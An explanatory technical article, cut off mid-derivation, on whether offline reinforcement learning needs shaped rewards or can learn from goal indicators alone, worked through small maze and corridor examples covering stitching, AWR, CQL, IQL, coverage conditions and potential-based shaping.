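# Goal Indicators and Shaped Rewards in Offline Reinforcement Learning

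## Offline reinforcement learning, goal indicators and shaped rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to what happens. In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the agent learns by acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed set of recordings that people or other programs produced earlier. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as an example. A half-trained program would not be allowed to experiment on patients, but it could learn from existing records of past patients' treatment.

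Offline reinforcement learning still requires someone to choose the reward. The simplest choice, a goal indicator, rewards the agent only when it reaches the goal. A shaped reward also scores the steps along the way. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, argued that some behaviours need a shaped reward because the recordings never show those behaviours completed. Whether they are right depends on what an offline algorithm can learn from incomplete recordings. A very small example can show most of how this works.

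### A maze of eight cells

Five cells, A, B, C, D and G, form a corridor running from west to east, and G is the goal. Three dead ends open off the corridor: H north of B, E north of C, and F south of C. The agent can try to move in any of the four compass directions. A move into a wall leaves it in place, and the episode ends when it enters G.

The cell that the agent occupies is the state, s, and the move it tries is the action, a. A transition is one step: a state, an action, the reward r that follows and the next state s′. A trajectory is a run of such steps. A policy gives, for every state, the probability of each action. Suppose that the reward is 1 for entering G and 0 for every other step. Later rewards count for less, since a discount factor γ (0.9 in this maze) multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The return is the discounted sum

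R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and an agent that walks straight from A to G, in four steps, earns a return of 0.9³, or 0.729.

The value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Under the policy of always heading for G, the values of D, C, B and A are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Turning north at C wastes two steps, so Q(C, north) is 0.729 while Q(C, east) is 0.9. An agent that has the Q-values of the best policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

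Each of these numbers follows from its neighbour, because

Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′),

averaged over the possible next states if chance plays a part. Estimating the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one is called bootstrapping, and a good deal of what follows turns on it.

### Writing the reward down

For the maze, the goal indicator is

r(s, a, s′) = 1 if s′ = G, and 0 otherwise.

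When positions are continuous, the goal is a region. *Diffusion Forcing* (2024) describes the sparse reward in Maze2D, a benchmark in which the agent pushes a ball through a maze, as 1 within a radius of 0.5 of the goal and 0 elsewhere. Some researchers prefer the values 0 and −1. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) subtracts 1 from every reward in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. In the eight-cell maze, if episodes have no time limit, this subtraction turns a return of R into 10R − 10, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The straight walk from A then scores −2.71, and never arriving scores −10.

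Often nobody can write the goal condition as a formula. Stanford CS 224R's *Conservative Offline RL and Reward Learning*, a set of lecture slides, uses the task of putting a pencil case behind a notebook. The usual remedy is a success classifier: one collects examples of states that solve the task and states that do not, trains a model C to tell them apart, and uses its output as the reward. As a goal indicator it reads

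r(s, a, s′) = 1 if C(s′) > ½, and 0 otherwise.

Without the threshold, a classifier that outputs 0.3 at D and 0.1 at A distinguishes between states short of the goal, so its output is a shaped reward by the definition used here. A known weakness of classifiers is that the agent may find states that are unlike any training example and that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. The slides suggest adding the states that the agent visits to the examples of failure, but an offline learner can't do this because it collects no new experience.

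A shaped reward for the maze could be

r(s, a, s′) = exp(−d(s′)),

where d counts the steps from a cell to G. Entering G pays 1, entering D pays 0.37, C 0.14, B 0.05 and A 0.02. The reward that Shin and colleagues use as the true one in Maze2D is likewise an exponential function of the distance to the goal. Such rewards look harmless and need not be. An agent that stands in D and pushes against the wall for ever collects 0.37 at every step, a return of about 3.7, whereas stepping into G pays 1 and ends the episode. The best policy under this reward never reaches the goal! Potential-based shaping avoids the trap by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the original reward, for some function Φ of the state, which provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

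### What changes when the agent cannot look

Shaping is easy to justify in online reinforcement learning. An untrained agent in a maze of ten thousand cells, rewarded only by a goal indicator, will wander and receive zero reward, perhaps forever, because it cannot tell a step towards the goal from a step away from it until it has reached the goal once. A reward that increases along the way leads the agent to the goal.

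None of this carries over to the offline setting, because the dataset exists before anyone chooses the reward. Levine and colleagues place exploration outside the scope of offline algorithms and note that discovering high-reward regions may be impossible if the dataset has no transitions from them. A shaped reward can change the reward values of recorded transitions, but it cannot add new transitions. Shin and colleagues, for example, learn a reward, label every transition in the dataset with it, and then run an ordinary offline algorithm on the result.

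Offline learning still requires credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), the collection of offline datasets that contains Maze2D and AntMaze, includes sparse-reward tasks partly because a fixed dataset lets researchers study credit assignment separately from exploration. So if shaping helps offline, it must do so by making credit easier to assign or by expressing something that the goal indicator leaves out.

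Everything also depends on coverage, meaning which states and actions the dataset contains and how often.

### Stitching

Suppose the maze dataset holds two trajectories. In the first, the agent starts at A, walks east through B to C, then turns north into E and stays there, pushing against the wall. In the second, it starts at F, goes north to C, then east through D to G. Neither trajectory completes the task of getting from A to G. But both pass through C, so joining the first trajectory up to C with the second from C onward gives A, B, C, D, G, a path that is not in the dataset.

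Fu and colleagues call this stitching, and they contrast it with generalisation beyond the dataset, because every step of the new path is already in the data. Levine and colleagues give the example of a robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and could probably learn to make one with onions and carrots. Most offline algorithms have no separate procedure for stitching. According to *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier ones have mainly stitched implicitly, through repeated bootstrapping. How well an algorithm stitches therefore depends on how it estimates values.

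### Weighting the recorded actions

The simplest way to learn from recordings is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to imitate the recorded actions and needs no reward. At C, the dataset contains one move north and one move east, so a cloned policy goes each way half the time.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, introduced, is imitation with a thumb on the scale. The algorithm first fits V(s) to the returns observed from each state. It then imitates the recorded actions, giving each one the weight

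exp((R − V(s)) / β),

where R is the return that followed the action in the recording and β sets how sharply the weights differ. The difference R − V(s) is the advantage, the amount by which the action did better than was usual in that state. At C, going east led to a return of 0.9 and going north to 0, so V(C) is 0.45. With β at 0.3 the weights are about 4.5 and 0.22, and the learned policy goes east 95% of the time. Since east is also the only action on record at A and at B, the agent usually gets from A to G.

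This fails if we add a third recording in which the agent starts at A, goes east to B, turns north into H and stays there. Both actions recorded at B now have a return of 0, north because H is a dead end and east because the only agent that went that way turned the wrong way at C. AWR therefore gives them equal weight. The evidence that C is a good state is in the recording that started at F, but that recording never passed through B, and an observed return reflects only what happened in its own recording.

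The distinction is less clear in practice. Peng and colleagues found that observed returns were noisy, so their implementation of AWR instead uses a blend of observed rewards and bootstrapped values, which lets some value pass between trajectories. Kostrikov and colleagues still class AWR as a "single-step" method, one that estimates how good the recorded behaviour is and improves on it once.

### Bootstrapping, with caution

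The alternative is to apply Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′) repeatedly, each time setting a state's value to that of its best available action. This breaks the tie at B in the maze. V(C) becomes 0.9, so Q(B, east) becomes 0.81, while Q(B, north) stays at 0 because the agent's only action in H was to stay.

Even a single-step method that bootstraps would break this tie, since the average value of C, 0.45, is above zero. Single-step methods and methods that bootstrap repeatedly differ more clearly when good data are rare. Kostrikov and colleagues built a small U-shaped maze with a reward of 10 for entering the goal and zero elsewhere, in which a quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random cell. The dataset held one optimal trajectory and 99 trajectories of random actions. The single-step method's values fell towards zero too quickly with distance from the goal, and the resulting policy was poor. Their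 own algorithm, which bootstraps repeatedly, recovered values close to the true ones from the same goal indicator.

Repeated bootstrapping can fail when an action is missing from the data. No recording shows the agent going north at D, but a neural network will still output some number for Q(D, north). If that number is 3, which no policy in this maze can earn, an algorithm that looks for the best action will choose north. Q(C, east) then becomes 2.7, Q(B, east) becomes 2.43, and the error spreads through the maze. An online agent would try the move, hit the wall and correct its estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that nothing corrects the error offline.

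The common response is pessimism, the practice of assigning low value to actions or states that the data do not cover. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the algorithm of Kumar and colleagues, minimises over the dataset the average of

½(Q(s, a) − (r + γQ(s′, a′)))² + α(Q(s, ã) − Q(s, a)),

where a is the recorded action, and a′ and ã are actions that the current policy would choose in s′ and in s. The squared term is the ordinary bootstrapping error. The other term lowers the Q-values of whatever the policy favours and raises those of what the recordings contain, and it vanishes where the two agree. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough the estimated value of the policy, at recorded states, is with high probability no greater than its true value. The spurious 3 at D gets pushed down.

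Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov and colleagues, has no such penalty because it never evaluates an unrecorded action. To approximate the value of the best recorded action in a state, it fits V(s) to the recorded Q-values with an asymmetric squared error, controlled by a parameter τ. At τ = 0.9, the error weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. At C the recorded Q-values are 0.9 and 0. An ordinary average gives 0.45, τ = 0.9 gives 0.81, and as τ approaches 1 the result approaches 0.9. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that offline learning can improve a policy without explicitly maximising over unsupported actions. IQL then extracts its policy by advantage-weighted regression, so the two families share a last step but get their values differently.

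*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces ATAC, an algorithm that is pessimistic relative to the recorded behaviour. The critic is trained to find Q-values that are consistent with the data but minimise the learned policy's estimated advantage over the recorded actions, while the policy is trained to maximise that advantage. A parameter β, unrelated to the one in AWR, sets how closely the Q-values must fit the recorded rewards and transitions. Under the paper's assumptions, the policy does at least as well as the recorded behaviour for every β ≥ 0, and with a suitable β it competes with the best policy that the data cover. At β = 0, the algorithm ignores the rewards and resembles behaviour cloning.

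### The claim, and three cases it runs together

Shin and colleagues designed new tasks to show why a learner sometimes needs a shaped reward and not just "a goal indicator". They learned the rewards from preference queries, in which a person picks the better of two recorded segments. They stress that the agent learned the target behaviours even though the data contained no successful or complete examples of them. In one task, the agent learned to circle an open maze counter-clockwise from recordings of trips between random points.

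For contrast, they cite *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) as offline work that uses a goal classifier as the reward. The paper fits that description only loosely. Its algorithm collects a new trajectory in each round, and its classifier predicts future success by bootstrapping from its own prediction at the next step, which makes it more like a value function than a goal indicator.

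"Never complete" can mean several things, and they call for different answers. One possibility is that the data includes the goal, but no single recording runs from the start all the way to it. In the eight-cell maze, for example, nobody walked from A to G, yet the goal indicator with bootstrapping is enough to find the path. The lack of a complete success therefore does not by itself make shaping necessary, although shaping may still help in larger mazes or when value estimates are imperfect.

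The goal may instead be absent from the data. If the recording that started at F loses its last step and stops at D, the goal indicator is 0 on every transition. Every value is then 0, and AWR gives all actions the same weight, which is behaviour cloning. The distance-based reward still ranks D above C and C above B, so it can bring the agent as far as D. Entering G from there requires an action that no one has tried in D, and pessimistic algorithms are designed to avoid such actions. The agent reaches G only if the network generalises from the eastward moves it has seen in other states.

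Finally, the desired behaviour may not consist of reaching a state. An agent circling counter-clockwise passes through the same positions as one circling clockwise, and no set of positions counts as having finished, so a reward for circling has to depend on the direction of motion. This reward could still be simple, say 1 for every counter-clockwise step and 0 for any other, and it can be written as a function of the state because the state in the open maze includes velocity. Whether to call it shaped is partly a matter of definition, but it is not a goal indicator in the sense of a reward for arriving. Another of the new tasks, reaching a goal while avoiding a forbidden region, also belongs here, because an indicator on the final state gives the same reward for the detour as for the forbidden short cut. Balancing a pole on a moving cart is a borderline case. An indicator can describe the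 set of upright states, but the agent has to stay in that set, and Shin and colleagues scored the task by counting the time steps that met such a condition.

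## What a goal indicator can teach from a fixed dataset

In the eight-cell maze, a goal indicator was enough to learn from even without a complete successful run in the data, because the data contained the goal and every step on the way to it. A corridor of five states, numbered 0 to 4, is small enough to show exactly when this works. The agent can step forwards or backwards. Entering state 4, the goal, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

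### Two halves of a journey

Suppose the dataset holds two recordings. In one the agent walks from 0 to 2 and stops, and in the other it walks from 2 to 4. Bootstrapping sets every value to zero and then sweeps repeatedly through the four recorded transitions. In the first sweep, only the update for the step from 3 to 4 changes a value, setting V(3) to 1. The second sweep raises V(2) to 0.9, the third raises V(1) to 0.81, and the fourth raises V(0) to 0.729. Further sweeps change nothing. The reward in the second recording has raised the values of states 0 and 1, which appear only in the first, because the update for the step from 1 to 2 uses the current value of state 2, whichever recording that value came from.

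A learner that relies only on observed returns assigns 1 to the step from 3, 0.9 to the step from 2, and 0 to both steps of the first recording. This does no harm in this dataset because each state has only one recorded action, the right one, so plain imitation would also reach the goal.

As at B in the eight-cell maze, the difference appears once a state has two recorded actions. If we add a third recording, a single step back from 1 to 0, bootstrapping gives 0.81 for going forwards from 1 and 0.9 × 0.729, or 0.656, for going back. The observed returns are both 0, so an agent trained with AWR turns back half the time. It still reaches the goal, since it can only go back one state, but it takes an average of four steps, instead of two, to get from 0 to 2. Peng and colleagues got somewhat worse results when they switched AWR to observed returns alone, though their agent kept collecting new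 data during those experiments.

### The coverage condition

There is an exact version of the idea that the data contain enough. Let d^π(s, a) be the discounted share of its time that a policy π spends taking action a in state s:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Let μ(s, a) be the share of that same state and action in the dataset. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the single-policy concentrability coefficient C^π as the smallest number for which

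d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C^π for every s and a.

A positive number divided by zero counts as infinite. The coefficient for the optimal policy is written C\*, and the coverage condition requires C\* to be finite. This means the data must include everything the optimal policy does, but may omit what only bad policies do.

With the original two recordings, the best policy makes four moves. Their discounted shares of the time before the episode ends are 0.291, 0.262, 0.236 and 0.212. Each move makes up a quarter of the dataset, so the largest ratio is 0.291/0.25 and C\* is 1.16. If the dataset matched the best policy, C\* would be 1.

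This definition does not refer to trajectories. Rashidinejad and colleagues treat the dataset as a collection of independently drawn transitions, so one could cut the recordings into single steps and shuffle them without changing μ or C\*. One recording of the whole walk from 0 to 4 contains the same four transitions as the two halves, so it has the same coefficient even though it shows a complete success. Li, Misra and colleagues rely on the same condition in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* and point out that it does not require the data to come from a single policy or to include every state and action.

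Some methods need recordings of complete successes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes importance sampling, which estimates how good a new policy is by reweighting whole recordings. It multiplies each recording's return by a weight, which is the product, over all steps, of the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. Suppose the old policy started at 0 and chose its direction at random, and the new policy always goes forwards. A recording of a straight walk to the goal gets a weight of 2⁴, or 16, and a recording with any backward step gets 0. Under a goal indicator, only recordings of a straight walk to the goal contribute to the estimate. In a corridor of 300 steps, the chance of such a recording is one in 2³⁰⁰.

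Jiang and Xie call this the "curse of horizon". Methods based on value functions avoid it by using the Markov property, which says that the future depends on the present state and not on how the agent got there. There are exponentially many sequences of actions, but they pass through the same few states, so the dataset only needs to cover those states.

The Markov property therefore lets the algorithm learn without a recording of a complete success, but the property can fail. If a robot reaches state 2 in the first recording with a nearly empty battery, and the state leaves out the battery charge, the robot may be unable to follow the joined path. If the state includes the charge, the two recordings no longer share a state, so the algorithm cannot join them there. Continuous positions cause a milder version of this problem, because two recordings rarely pass through exactly the same point.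 The algorithm then has to generalise between nearby states before it can stitch the recordings together.

### Why coverage of one policy can be enough

A finite C\* is not enough for an algorithm that treats all its estimates as equally reliable. Such an algorithm also needs enough data on bad policies, or it may mistake one of them for the best. Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate this with a single state in which the best action always gives a reward of ½, while each of the others gives 1 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise. Even if nearly all the data come from the best action, another action may have been tried only once and happened to give 1, in which case it has the highest average in the data.

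Pessimism corrects this by subtracting a penalty from each average,

b = √(log(2A/δ) / 2n),

where A is the number of actions, n is the number of trials of the action in question, and δ is a small probability of error that one is willing to accept. With 100 actions and δ at 0.001, the penalty is 2.47 after one trial and 0.08 after 900. The lucky action's score falls to −1.47, and the best action keeps 0.42.

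Jiang and Xie prove the equivalent for problems with many steps. Their bound on how far the learned policy falls short grows with the largest C^π among all candidate policies without pessimism, but only with the C^π of the comparison policy when pessimism is used. The comparison policy need not be optimal, so a pessimistic algorithm with enough data does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

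How much data is enough depends on C\*. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a number of transitions of the order of

S · H² · C\* / ε²

suffices to come within ε of the optimal return, where S is the number of states and H the number of steps in an episode. Suppose the step from 3 to 4 makes up only a thousandth of the corridor data. Its ratio is then 0.212/0.001, or 212, and the bound is about 180 times what it was. A goal that the recordings rarely reach is expensive to learn from, but the indicator still works.

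This bound on the number of transitions applies when the algorithm can store a separate value for every state. With neural networks, coverage alone is not enough. Jiang and Xie recall an old result that repeatedly refitting Q to r + γQ(s′, a′) can diverge even with infinite data, perfect fitting and a one-parameter family of functions that contains the right answer. Their own bounds, with and without pessimism, allow for approximate values but also assume Bellman completeness, meaning that the update turns any function the model can represent into another function it can represent. A larger network may violate this assumption where a smaller one satisfied it. Changing the reward changes the update, so it can also make the assumption more or less plausible. Shaping might therefore help even where the goal indicator in principle carries all the information needed.

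### Deleting the last step

Without the transition from 3 to 4, the dataset contains only the transitions from 0 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 0, all with zero reward. Each update becomes Q(s, a) = 0.9 V(s′), so the initial values shrink with each sweep and settle at zero. The exception is state 3, which has no recorded action, so the data do not determine its value. A pessimistic algorithm would give it the lowest possible return, which is also zero under this reward.

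Whether the dataset contains the goal depends partly on how broadly the goal is defined. *Goal-conditioned Offline Reinforcement Learning through State Space Partitioning* (Wang, Jin and Montana, 2023) gives a reward of 1 whenever the squared distance to the goal is at most a chosen threshold. In the corridor, a threshold of 1 makes state 3 count as a success. The values of states 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the agent learns to walk to state 3 and stop there. Stopping near the goal may be good enough when moving a ball through a maze, but it is unlikely to be when fitting a key into a lock.

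With the original goal, C\* is infinite because the best policy steps forwards from 3 and the dataset never does. According to the survey, no algorithm in this case can guarantee to do better than the policy that produced the data. This is because the dataset would fit an imagined second corridor equally well, in which stepping forwards from 3 sends the agent back to 0 and some other action leads to the goal.

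Pessimistic algorithms still have their other guarantee, that they nearly match the best policy the data cover. Under the indicator, this guarantee is worthless because every covered policy has a return of zero. A shaped reward makes it meaningful because the best covered policy is then the one that reaches state 3.

### From zero reward to imitation

An algorithm whose rewards are all zero still produces a policy. Shin and colleagues work out which one for AWR. When the observed returns R are all zero, the fitted V(s) is zero in every state. AWR then chooses the policy π that maximises the average, over the dataset, of

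log π(a|s) · exp((R − V(s)) / β).

The exponent is zero, so every weight is exp(0) = 1, which leaves only the average of log π(a|s), the same objective that behaviour cloning maximises. Neither β nor the reward has any effect. The same happens in the last step of IQL, where the exponent contains Q(s, a) − V(s), once Q and V are both zero.

In the shortened corridor, the cloned policy turns back at state 1 half the time and otherwise continues to state 3, where it has nothing to imitate. The reward contributes nothing to this, and the agent gets within one step of the goal because the recordings mostly head in the right direction.

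Shin and colleagues add a caveat about rewards that are constant but not zero. If every step pays c, a recording with n steps left has a return of

c(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ),

which depends on n. When all the recordings from a state are equally long, the advantages are zero and AWR is behaviour cloning again. When some end sooner than others, a positive c favours the actions that begin long recordings, and a negative c favours those that begin short ones. Take a state with two recorded actions, one followed by a recording of 2 steps and the other by one of 5. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9 the returns are 1.9 and 4.1, and at β = 1 AWR takes the second action 90% of the time. With c = −1 it takes the first action 90% of the time.

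Episode length therefore carries information about the task. If episodes end when a robot falls over, it can learn to stay upright from a constant reward of 1. With a constant reward of −1 and episodes that end at the goal, it learns to reach the goal quickly. Li and colleagues attribute some of the good policies that offline algorithms learn from meaningless rewards to such differences in episode length.

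The leak also affects goal indicators with the values 0 and −1. In the shortened corridor, with recordings that never reach the goal, every step has a reward of −1. If the algorithm treats the end of a recording as an interruption and assumes the lowest possible value for state 3, all values converge to −10 and don't favor any step over another. If it treats the end of a recording as the end of the episode, with no further reward, every state where a recording stops looks like a goal. The step from 1 to 2 has a value of −1 because the first recording stops at 2, and the step back from 1 to 0 has the same value because the third recording stops at 0.

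### A goal a thousand steps away

Even when the data cover the whole route, the indicator's signal can become too faint to use. The following sums are an illustration with an assumed error, not a measurement. Make the corridor very long, let every step cost 1 until the agent is at the goal, where it earns 0, and set the discount factor to 0.99. The value of a state k steps from the goal is

V(k) = −(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99ᵏ⁻¹) = −(1 − 0.99ᵏ) / 0.01,

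and it exceeds the value of the next state out by 0.99ᵏ. This gap is 0.049 at 300 steps and 0.00004 at 1,000, where the values themselves are close to −100. Suppose the learned values are off by 0.05%, which would be an excellent fit for a neural network. Near −100 that is an error of 0.05, so beyond about 300 steps it hides the difference between neighbouring states.

For comparison, suppose the reward at each step is minus the agent's current distance from the goal. The value of a state 1,000 steps from the goal is then about −90,100, and neighbouring states differ by about 100. The same relative error is now 45, so neighbouring states can mostly still be ranked correctly.

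| Steps to the goal | Gap between neighbours, indicator | 0.05% error, indicator | Gap between neighbours, minus distance | 0.05% error, minus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.005 | 10.5 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.032 | 63.8 | 1.9 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 95.1 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.050 | 100.0 | 45.1 |

The shaped reward has a limit too, at about 2,100 steps, where the error exceeds the gap. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (Venugopal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated value errors under a sparse reward in a very large maze, using the same discount factor and relative noise level. The order of the values already broke down far from the goal.

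The comparison depends on whether the error is assumed to be proportional to the value or fixed. If the indicator gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, each state is worth 1% less than its neighbour nearer the goal, so an error of 0.05% of the value would not hide the order at any distance. A fixed error of 0.0005 across the whole corridor is more plausible, because a network whose outputs run from 0 to 1 is unlikely to be accurate to within 0.05% of a value of 0.00004. With that fixed error, the limit of about 300 steps applies again. The shaped reward also does worse under a fixed error than under a proportional one. In a corridor of 1,000 steps, an error of 45 everywhere would hide the order of roughly the last 60 steps before the goal, where neighbouring values differ by less than 45.

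Discounting matters even more. Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, analyse a similar corridor, also with −1 per step and 0 at the goal, but with no discounting. Their explanation of the difficulty is that a wrong step far from the goal costs little, since the agent can correct it at the next step, while errors in the value grow with distance. They assume independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of σ times the true value. An agent T steps from the goal compares the two states on either side of it, and picks the wrong direction with probability

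Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ at 0.0005, this comes to 0.2% at 1,000 steps and 17% at 3,000. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same noise, the choice at 1,000 steps is a coin toss. So most of the damage in the table comes from combining the indicator with a discount factor that is too low for the distance, and one could raise the discount factor without touching the reward. At 0.999 the gap at 1,000 steps is 0.37 and the error 0.32, which is at least a usable signal.

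This remedy weakens the theoretical guarantee. For a pessimistic form of value iteration, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall that grows as (1 − γ) to the power −5/2. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the bound about 316 times larger, while the range of possible returns grows only tenfold. This is a worst-case upper bound, and a corridor is far from the worst case, but it suggests that a long horizon needs considerably more data.

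Shaping has its own drawback, because the designer has to supply the distances. In a corridor, they are easy to measure. In a winding maze, straight-line distance ranks a dead end just across a wall from the goal above most of the correct route. The number of steps along the shortest path would be a better measure, but a designer who knew it for every state would already have solved most of the problem.

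## What potential-based shaping guarantees, and what it cannot add

A shaped reward that uses distances to the goal carelessly can change which policy is best. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away. It therefore learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting a reward on part of each lap.

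The same thing can happen in the five-state corridor, where entering state 4 gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose every forward step adds a bonus of 0.3. From state 3, entering the goal gives 1.3. Stepping back to state 2 and then alternating between the two states forever gives 0.3 on every second step, for a discounted return of 0.9 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.42, so the best policy never enters the goal. With a bonus of 0.2, the returns are 1.2 for entering the goal and about 0.95 for alternating, so the agent goes to the goal.

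A learner may take a while to discover such a loop. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues placed an agent in a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and gave it a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Over 100 episodes, the agent got worse at reaching the goal.

### The theorem and its proof

The remedy is to take back, on the way out, what the agent earned on the way in. Let Φ, the potential, be any bounded function of the state, and let γ be less than 1. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding

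F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

To see why, add up the extra reward along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After T steps only the two ends of the sum are left,

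γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to zero and Φ stays bounded, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence this number, because it depends only on where the trajectory starts. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and for every policy π

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ is the Q-value under the shaped reward. As Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, points out, this means that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

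An agent may earn shaping reward on individual steps around a loop, but looping never gains it anything, because the discounted total of the shaping reward is the same for every policy (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). In the eight-cell maze, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal, so that Φ(D) = −1 and Φ(G) = 0. An agent that stands in D and pushes against the wall earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 at every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 1 over an infinite time. An agent that steps into G earns the same shaping reward of 1 all at once, plus the reward for reaching the goal.

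### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without some knowledge of the environment, any transformation other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a suboptimal policy look best. For example, the bonus for forward steps was harmless in the corridor at 0.2 but not at 0.3, and one needs to know the length of the loop and the size of the goal reward to find the limit.

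Potential-based shaping is sufficient but not necessary to preserve the optimal policies of a single known task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve them, which is wider. An offline learner usually knows the environment only through its recordings, so the converse, which was proved for an unknown environment, applies to it, at least outside the states that the data cover.

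Small departures from the potential-based form can change the optimal policy. For example, suppose the shaping term omits the discount factor and becomes Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If Φ is 2 in states 2 and 3 of the corridor and 0 at the goal, pacing between those states earns a reward of 0, while entering the goal earns 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent paces forever. With the discount factor included, each step of pacing earns −0.2, for a discounted total of −2, and entering the goal is again better by the original margin of 1.

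### When the goal indicator never fires

Now apply the theorem to recordings in which nobody reaches the goal. The result is a direct consequence, worked out here from the identity above and not quoted from a paper. If the original reward is zero on every recorded transition, then the original Q-values are zero as well, and

Q′(s, a) = −Φ(s)

for every recorded action. One can check this by putting V′(s′) = −Φ(s′) into the bootstrapping equation:

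γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(−Φ(s′)) = −Φ(s).

The right-hand side does not contain the action. Whatever the potential is, no action is better than any other.

The shortened corridor, without the step from 3 to 4, illustrates this. We add a step back from 3 to 2 so that every state has a recorded action, and set each state's potential to its number so that it rises towards the goal.

| Recorded step | Shaping reward | 0.9 × value of next state | Q-value |
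|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.8 | −1.8 | −1 |
| 1 to 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.7 | −2.7 | −2 |
| 3 to 2 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −3 |

The immediate rewards favour moving forwards, since a step forwards from 1 gives a reward of 0.8 and a step back gives −1. But the step forwards takes the agent to a state with higher potential, which it later loses, and over an infinite future the later losses exactly offset the gain.

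A better potential does not help. The best candidate would be the true value function of the full task, which is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for states 0 to 3. With this potential, every forward step earns 0 and the step back from state 1 earns −0.154, so the right action has the higher immediate reward. Yet bootstrapping to convergence on the shortened data gives both actions in state 1 the same value, −0.81. A learner with a lower discount factor than the one in F would go forwards, but F would no longer have the potential-based form for that learner, so the theorem would not apply.

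The same is true of the common offline algorithms. In AWR and IQL every advantage is zero, so both imitate the recordings as they would without shaping. In CQL, if one adds F to the reward and replaces Q with Q − Φ in the objective, the potentials cancel in the squared term. They also cancel in the penalty, because both Q-values there belong to the same state. With a separate entry for every state and action, CQL therefore learns the same policy with and without shaping, whatever the original reward.

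Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a related conclusion for online learning. They derive bounds on how large a potential may be for a learner's first visits to the goal to be rewarding. These bounds can hold only if the original reward is higher at the goal than elsewhere. They note that potential-based shaping cannot create the incentive to finish in the goal. An online agent may still reach the goal by chance and receive the original reward there. If a fixed dataset does not include the goal, an agent trained only on that dataset cannot discover it this way, and potential-based shaping cannot supply it.

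### Recordings that stop

The derivation relied on an infinite future, and real recordings end. A learner that uses observed returns adds up the rewards only as far as the last recorded step. If a recording ends in state s_T, the shaped return from step t is then

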